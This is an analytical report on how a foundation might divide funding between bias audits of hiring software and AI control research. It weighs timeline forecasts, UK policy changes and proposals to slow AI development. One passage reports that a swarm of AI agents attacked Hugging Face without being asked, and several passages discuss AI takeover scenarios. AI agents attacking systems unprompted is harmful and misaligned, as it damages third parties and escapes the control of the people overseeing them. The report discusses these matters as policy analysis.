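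On D2, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, because concern about a very large risk can lead people to consider many others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs but judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on D1 to D3, but those premises leave out the simpler mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe, in which money and time run out. That mechanism would work even if no executive tried to influence the debate. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks, so critics may want a more independent judgement.

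### Research money and staff

Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on attention and funding from a review of 2023, when existential risk from AI suddenly became a major news story. The review found that Google searches for algorithmic bias increased afterwards, and that several critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most related topics, a moderate negative effect on searches for copyright, and a moderate positive effect on searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

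The Ford Foundation's grants to two groups that work on present harms also rose. In 2021 it gave the League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

The reviewer, who works in AI governance and leans toward the long-term camp, considers each kind of evidence weak on its own and admits that the statistical model leaves out some likely causes. Funders can take many months to respond to a change in public mood, and the data stop in 2023. Work on present harms might also have received even more money if existential risk had stayed out of the news.

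The review also includes some evidence for crowding out. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four risk roundtables covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with harms such as bias. That division of labour is reasonable if those other bodies do deal with these harms.

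Safety work on current AI systems and work on advanced AI may hardly compete for money. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an article published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2018) described the two budgets as growing and barely overlapping. Much of the money for work on advanced AI came from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Musk, who were unlikely to pay for safety work that only helped with current systems. She also thought that long-term work had drawn away a negligible number of researchers, partly because the two problems attract different kinds of people. But the field was still very small in 2018, so her judgement about staff may no longer hold.

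Krakovna's argument about money depends on who is paying. A donor who cares only about advanced AI won't move money to audits if they reject the control research. The foundation in the example, however, is considering all three proposals and would spend the money on another if it turned one down, so its own budget can be zero-sum even if total funding for the two fields is not.

### Evaluating a risk and judging its politics

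Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish evaluating particular risks from the politics of risk. Evaluating a risk means estimating how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The politics of risk includes who gains influence when a danger is widely discussed, and which people and problems the discussion leaves out.

One recommendation is to evaluate both problems with the risk assessment methods that companies already use. In the accompanying illustration, human extinction caused by AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias has a lower impact but is extremely likely. An organisation can respond to each in proportion, just as a chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing to replace a business model that depends on fossil fuels.

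The distraction hypothesis is a claim about politics, and its truth does not depend on how dangerous advanced AI is. The foundation therefore cannot refute it by showing that control research is important. Sætra and Danaher note that if attention is scarce, someone might conclude that it is right to suppress some kinds of discussion. They would rather have the two sides examine how scarce attention and resources are. They doubt that this will satisfy critics who think talk of extinction hides a more sinister agenda, since those critics see even the choice of which risks to compare as political.

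### Whether the UK dropped bias

Official remits are easier to check than attention because governments publish them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four early priorities for the new institute's testing of AI. One is societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The others are capabilities that criminals or other attackers could misuse, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes work ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute later recruited the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts.

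On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the Institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the Institute's work would not change. Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

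This is wrong as a description of the remit, because the 2023 documents clearly include bias. It may be closer to the truth about the Institute's daily work, since staff may spend little time on a subject in their remit. The government did remove bias from the Institute's stated focus, but these documents do not show how much research stopped as a result. The Independent's article *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who was among those who objected.

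The government defended itself by arguing that work on bias belonged elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely. According to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by Kyle's former department, DSIT, the challenge provided just over £465,000 for four projects and ended in March 2025, the month after his letter.

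One of those projects gave language models nearly identical CVs with different names. It found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a software post. The challenge paid for useful research, but it was too small and too short to replace a permanent programme.

The department had also closed a separate team that worked on such questions, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In January 2025, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* that other parts of government would take over its work. The work may have continued, but it is harder for outsiders to see how many people are doing it.

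### Long-term concern or politics

Long-term concern could have contributed to the change. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said it would be catastrophic to lose control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of tasks. He said that losing control must be avoided "at all costs".

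But most of the speech points to other motives. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised economic growth. He said the Institute's scientists were not politicians and were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, so he was treating bias as a political question that scientists should avoid. Fortune compared his remarks with another call to be less risk-averse about AI. The new team he announced would study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. If fear of much more capable AI had been the reason for dropping bias, the main new effort would more likely have focused on loss of control.

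The timing also counts against the distraction hypothesis. The government included bias in the Institute's remit in November 2023, when the summit had made existential risk unusually prominent. It removed bias when the responsible minister was dismissing pessimists. Politics and national security therefore explain the change better than long-term concern does. But ministers do not always state their motives, and a focus on "the most serious risks" may have made the narrower remit easier to defend.

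The *International AI Safety Report* has also narrowed its scope, limiting its 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose this focus because policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited. This definition excludes a screening program built on old technology, even if it does a great deal of harm.

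The report's narrower scope could mean that it covers bias less, but the definition alone does not show how much coverage changed from the 2025 edition. The scope also does not show a preference for distant dangers, since it includes cyberattacks and harms from AI-generated media, for which there is already strong evidence. The foundation should not judge how much a problem matters by how much space the report gives it.

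### Signs of crowding out in the foundation's own grants

The foundation can get better evidence about its own decisions by recording them. It should look at spending amounts as well as shares. Suppose it plans to spend $6 million on bias and oversight and $4 million on control research. The table shows two ways the share for bias and oversight could fall to 40%.

| What happens | Bias and oversight | Control research | Share for bias and oversight |
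|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $6 million | $4 million | 60% |
| A new donor adds $5 million for control research only | $6 million | $9 million | 40% |
| The board moves $2 million to control research | $4 million | $6 million | 40% |

A simple ratio separates the two cases:

crowding out = fall in spending on one problem ÷ rise in spending on the other

With the new donor, the result is 0 ÷ 5 = 0. When the board moves money, it is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so every extra dollar for control research came from work on bias and oversight. The foundation should compare spending with a plan written in advance rather than with last year's budget, because spending might have changed anyway. It should also run the calculation in the other direction, because a scandal about hiring software could draw money away from control research.

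Staff can start spending less time on one field long before its budget changes, so the foundation should record how many hours they spend on each field. It should also keep a list of proposals that reviewers rated highly but the board rejected, along with the grants the board chose instead. If the board repeatedly rejects strong audit proposals and funds weaker control research, it probably has a preference that it has not written down.

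The same pressure can show up in applications. Auditors may start to claim that their work prevents catastrophes because they think the foundation now expects that claim. Some of these claims could be true, so the foundation should ask a few applicants what they would have proposed if they had thought it cared only about bias.

Finally, the foundation should be suspicious when anyone justifies dropping a problem by saying that another organisation covers it. It should first ask how much money and how many staff the work has, and when the funding ends. In February 2025, for example, a British funder would have learned that the Fairness Innovation Challenge had about a month left.

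## Decide what must be done now and what can wait

Delay affects the hiring audit and the control research differently. Every year without an audit, employers wrongly turn people away, and a later audit can't give those people the year back. The control research helps only if developers can use its results before the dangerous systems arrive.

If *T* is the time until those systems arrive and *L* is the lead time of a preventive measure, the timing rule is:

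value of a preventive measure = its full value if *L* < *T*, otherwise nothing

value of a bias remedy = the sum of its benefits in every year it operates

For example, suppose the research takes two years but the systems arrive in 18 months. The foundation would get nothing for its money, while a bias remedy that took six months to set up would have helped applicants for a year.

The rule also shows when the research can wait. A grant made at the end of 2026 would produce results at the end of 2028, and a grant from the next round, three years later, would produce them at the end of 2031. Funding the research now instead of in the next round makes a difference only if the dangerous systems arrive between those dates, because neither grant would produce results before the end of 2028 and both would have produced them by the end of 2031.

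In real projects, unfinished research may still help a developer, and late results could limit the harm from later systems. The rule is most accurate for irreversible harm.

### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters choose different milestones. One is the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

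Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", which must meet a higher standard. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Its milestone is the most demanding, because AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

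| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

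The last two rows are conditional on AI reaching the milestone before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of reaching it by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40%. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The early dates depend on a few uncertain inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, an excess of 1 over their normal speed. He expected the excess to double every five months and put the Automated Coder at a 20-fold speed-up, an excess of 19:

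log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured, the date is just one year later. If the excess doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030.

The AI Futures Project reached similar dates by two other methods, extrapolating time horizons and extrapolating AI companies' revenue. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

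Very early arrival is much less likely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. Redwood works on keeping AI under control, so its low estimate does not reflect indifference to the danger.

The foundation should time each measure by the AI milestone most relevant to it. An Automated Coder matters for the control research because it could speed up the AI research feedback loop. It would not immediately replace the screening software that employers already use, so an audit of that software could remain useful for years after an Automated Coder arrives. FRI's milestone is a better guide to when AI might transform hiring.

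Funding the research now would make a difference if dangerous systems arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. None of the medians in the table falls in that period, but that doesn't make arrival then unlikely. A median of mid-2028 leaves half the probability for later dates, and dangerous systems might follow an Automated Coder by a year or more. The foundation needs an estimate of the chance that dangerous systems arrive in that period, which a median alone can't provide.

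### Probability and leverage

Some people argue that very early scenarios deserve most of the effort because the danger would be greatest and the fewest people would have prepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes this. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each, it separates probability from leverage, the good that a unit of effort does if that scenario comes true. The two combine simply:

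priority of a scenario = probability × leverage

One good reason to focus on early scenarios is that AI is more likely to take control from humanity if society has little time to prepare, so there is more risk to remove. But in later scenarios, funders have more time to build up resources. The effective altruism community, a movement of donors and researchers that includes many people worried about AI, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. Researchers would also understand the problem better by then, but governments and other funders might already have taken the best opportunities.

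Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, a consideration it thinks people have neglected. Two Forethought authors each estimated the chance of a "near-best" future by multiplying four probabilities. All four assume that AI doesn't take over, and each after the first also assumes that the earlier conditions are met.

| Condition | Author 1: 2027 | Author 1: 2035 | Author 2: 2027 | Author 2: 2035 |
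|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Dividing the 2035 result by the 2027 result gives the break-even ratio:

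0.27 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.29

0.068 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 1.54

One percentage point of risk reduction in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both authors rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

These ratios are weak evidence, because the authors disagree almost fivefold about the chance of a near-best future and admit that on another day their estimates could easily have put 2027 ahead. They consider the concept more important than the numbers. A funder who looks only at how much risk a grant removes leaves out half of the calculation.

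The probability of each scenario can outweigh the other considerations. Suppose the foundation gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 40%. A grant designed for 2027 would have to remove four times as much risk as one designed for 2035 to make up for the lower probability, and five to six times as much once the break-even ratio is applied. This might be possible for work that hardly anyone else is doing, but the foundation can't assume it.

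Forethought's advice also depends on who is asking. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early scenarios. It suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects could not make good use of tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. That reason hardly applies to a foundation with $10 million. If the control research group already has staff and a plan, a grant to it is more like direct work, and the advice to funders fits better only if the group still has to recruit.

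The note compares ways of improving the long-term future, so it can help the foundation choose between control projects. It does not show how to divide money between those projects and the hiring audit.

### Work that later AI could do better

Another reason to wait is that more capable AI might do some of the work easily. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reason for some problems. For instance, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today helps only in the years before that happens. But they reject the broader view that people should make AI safe and leave every other problem to it.

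Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and they would then control any better system that came later. Other problems have solutions that are available only for a limited time. Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superintelligent AI to a 20% chance of having them all. They can agree to share them while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards.

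Time lags are the most relevant obstacle for the foundation. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and people take years to learn a subject, however clever AI is. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that work done now can make later AI more useful, for example by collecting good data or changing rules that stop officials from using it. They would mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and technology that changes people's preferences, both of which they expect to arrive late.

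Under a stricter version of the argument, a research question can wait unless someone shows a reason to answer it early. Human researchers are scarce, and if AI later does a hundred times as much work on a question, their work on it today will hardly matter.

This argument is much weaker if the help is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do so much work on a question that research done now keeps only a hundredth of its value, and a 50% chance that it will do nothing. The expected value of working now is:

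0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5

The prospect of help from AI only halves the value of the work. Research projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a project that AI might later take over may still be the better choice. If the chance of help is 90%, the value falls to about 11%, which is a good reason to choose something else.

The disagreement is therefore about how often anyone can be 90% sure. Someone who expects AI to transform research may think that level of confidence is reasonable for many questions. But AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, and people might need an answer earlier than they expected. AI companies might also keep the best systems to themselves, a possibility that a foundation outside those companies should take especially seriously.

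The foundation can apply this test within each proposal. Its auditors should start negotiating for suppliers' records now, because better AI won't shorten the negotiations. If employers hire a random sample of applicants, it also takes months to see how those people do the job. Writing test résumés can wait. In the control research, trials of how well people supervise current agents should start early because they need human participants and take time. Detailed plans for governing superintelligent systems are more likely to benefit from later AI.

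### A worked allocation

To see how timing affects the choice, suppose the same sum could pay for either a bias remedy or a preventive measure. The bias remedy prevents 1,000 wrongful rejections in its first year, and its yearly benefit grows by 35% as more employers use the software it corrects. If it works for nine years, the total is:

1,000 × (1.35⁹ − 1) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 39,700

If much more capable AI replaces all the software after one year, the total is only 1,000, unless the remedy's effects persist. If the replacement happens after three years, the total is about 4,170.

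The preventive measure takes two years. Suppose the board values having it ready in time as much as preventing 20,000 wrongful rejections. The next table compares the expected values when the board is unsure whether the advanced AI will arrive early or in nine years.

| Chance of early arrival | Early means one year: bias remedy | Early means one year: prevention | Early means three years: bias remedy | Early means three years: prevention |
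|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35,800 | 18,000 | 36,100 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 20,300 | 10,000 | 21,900 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 4,900 | 2,000 | 7,700 | 20,000 |

If early arrival means in one year, the bias remedy is the better choice at every probability, because the preventive measure won't be ready in time. A higher chance of early arrival then makes prevention less valuable. If early arrival means in three years, the preventive measure will be ready and the bias remedy will have had little time to accumulate benefits, so prevention becomes the better choice once the chance of early arrival passes 55%. Before the board treats "AI may arrive soon" as a reason to fund the research, it needs to know whether "soon" means before or after the research is finished.

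The 55% threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the early date at three years.

| Changed assumption | Prevention is worth more if the chance of early arrival is |
|---|---|
| None | Above 55% |
| Prevention is worth 10,000 rejections | Above 84% |
| Prevention is worth 30,000 rejections | Above 27% |
| Use of the software levels off at 4.5 times its present level | Above 34% |
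| The bias remedy loses a fifth of its effect each year | Any value |
| Half of the bias remedy's benefits continue after the AI arrives | No value |
| Prevention takes four years | No value |

The row in which growth levels off is probably more realistic than nine years of steady growth. About 22% of American firms used AI in the Census Bureau's survey, so adoption could grow at most about 4.5-fold. It is also realistic to assume that the remedy fades, since suppliers can change their models at any time. Fading reduces the nine-year total from 39,700 to about 12,500. The foundation could slow it by requiring suppliers to repeat the audit whenever they change the model.

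But the audit is worth more if its effects last. If it leads to a court ruling, or to contracts that also cover the next generation of software, applicants keep some of the benefit after the original program is gone. Slow adoption would also prolong the benefit, because many employers would still be using old software when the advanced AI arrived.

The weakest number in the calculation is 20,000. Suppose the board considers one death as bad as 1,000 wrongful rejections. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people would equal eight trillion rejections, so the preventive measure would be worth 20,000 rejections if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 2.5 in a billion. If it lowered the chance by one in a million, it would be worth eight million rejections, and no plausible forecast of timing would favour the audit. A board that distrusts probabilities too small to measure can reserve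 a share of the budget for each problem and use the timing rule to decide what to buy first with each share.

The comparison also assumes that the foundation can choose only once. If it will have similar money in three years, it can fund both measures and has to decide only which comes first. Postponing the bias remedy costs the benefits of its first three years, about 4,170 prevented rejections. Postponing prevention costs 20,000 if the AI arrives in three years and nothing if it arrives in nine. Prevention should therefore come first if the chance of early arrival is above:

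4,170 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 21%

This threshold is much lower than 55%, because most of the audit's benefits come late and would not be lost in a short delay. But A5, the premise that repairs work better before systems spread, raises the threshold again. If waiting three years makes the bias remedy 10% less effective in all later years, prevention should come first only if the chance is above 33%.

The top-ranked project also needn't get all the money. The first million dollars spent on obtaining suppliers' records may achieve more than the fifth. If returns diminish logarithmically, so that doubling the spending on a project always adds the same amount of value, the best split is proportional to the two expected values. With three years as the early date, the bias remedy should get 64% of the budget at a 10% chance of early arrival, 52% at 50% and 28% at 90%. Crossing the 55% threshold changes the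 ranking but barely changes the split. The board can therefore accept some disagreement about the exact probability unless it plans to fund only one project.

### Slowing development to gain time

The foundation could also support efforts to increase the time left. If developers slow capability growth to a fraction *s* of its expected pace, then:

new time left = old time left ÷ *s*

If AI capability grew at 60% of the expected pace, three years of expected growth would take five. A preventive measure with a four-year lead time would then be ready in time. Slower growth would not make the existing hiring software fairer, but the bias remedy would run for two more years and prevent about 5,800 more wrongful rejections.

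The most prominent recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing down AI development. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

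Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its training and safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and does not propose to halt training.

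The case for slowing development depends on what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believes that even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That much time would help research that would otherwise finish slightly late, but not research that needs another decade or has no funding. Slowing development and funding control research are therefore more useful together than separately.

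Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous and accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially through proposals that all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervision and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He thinks the relationship will probably be more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

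This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be a mistake. Legal powers and public funding for the evaluators would answer much of it. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at other companies. He recommends voluntary steps in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

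Companies might also slow public releases instead of research. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would give its users more time to prepare, but it would not delay the AI research feedback loop, which can run on unreleased models. Outsiders would also know less about what the best systems could do.

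Competition makes a real slowdown even harder. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, while critics such as the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Amodei fears that antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing on limits, and wants the government to grant waivers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies don't need to wait for a waiver to start improving safety.

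Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

A much longer delay would need action by both the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants the world to be ready when superintelligence comes and does not think people can prevent it for ever. Ten extra years would be enough for most of the measures the foundation might fund. But an agreement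 to delay would itself take time to negotiate. If that took four years and superintelligence was due in 2030, the two governments would have to begin at once.

Delay also does harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, more people will die with each year of delay, so supporters of a slowdown have to show that it removes enough risk to justify those deaths.

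The foundation should not plan on having extra time until someone outside the companies can confirm that development has slowed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training for a little more than two weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause was a real precaution, but it gives a two-year research project only about two more weeks.

### Observations that should trigger a review

The board should decide in advance what would make it reconsider, because after a dramatic news story it may reinterpret the evidence to suit what it already wants to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments and others agree on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. The foundation should act well before that point, since research started then would probably finish too late. The board could adjust the thresholds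 suggested below.

| Observation | Why it matters | What the board should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find that AI does a quarter of AI researchers' work | The feedback loop may soon leave too little time for long projects | Move control money to work that can finish within a year |
| The excess speed of AI-assisted programmers doubles every 3.5 months | Kokotajlo's calculation then gives late 2027 | The same, and check whether the research can deliver partial results |
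| That doubling takes ten months or more | The calculation then gives 2030 or later | Start the audits first and leave some research for the next round |
| The control research falls a year behind | Its results would arrive at the end of 2029 | Recalculate the chance that they come in time |
| A gap that a supplier corrected returns within a year | The bias remedy is fading | Pay for repeated audits instead of new ones |
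| The software's use stops growing | The nine-year total falls from 39,700 towards 9,000 | Lower the estimated value of the audit |
| A law gives evaluators power to enforce a slower pace | The time left increases | Fund preventive measures with longer lead times |
| The EU postpones its rules for high-risk systems again | Suppliers have less reason to pay for their own audits | Extend the audit grant |

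Anthropic estimated AI's share of its research work at 26% in August 2026. By that measure, the company has passed the threshold in the table's first row, but it used its own models to make the ratings. The board should ask for an independent estimate before it moves any money, and set a deadline for it so that the request does not become an excuse to wait.

Annual reviews would be too infrequent. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and nearly threefold in six months. A review every six months would give the board five chances to change course before the three-year grants end. To make those reviews useful, the foundation should release the money in instalments and state in each agreement which results could change the next instalment.
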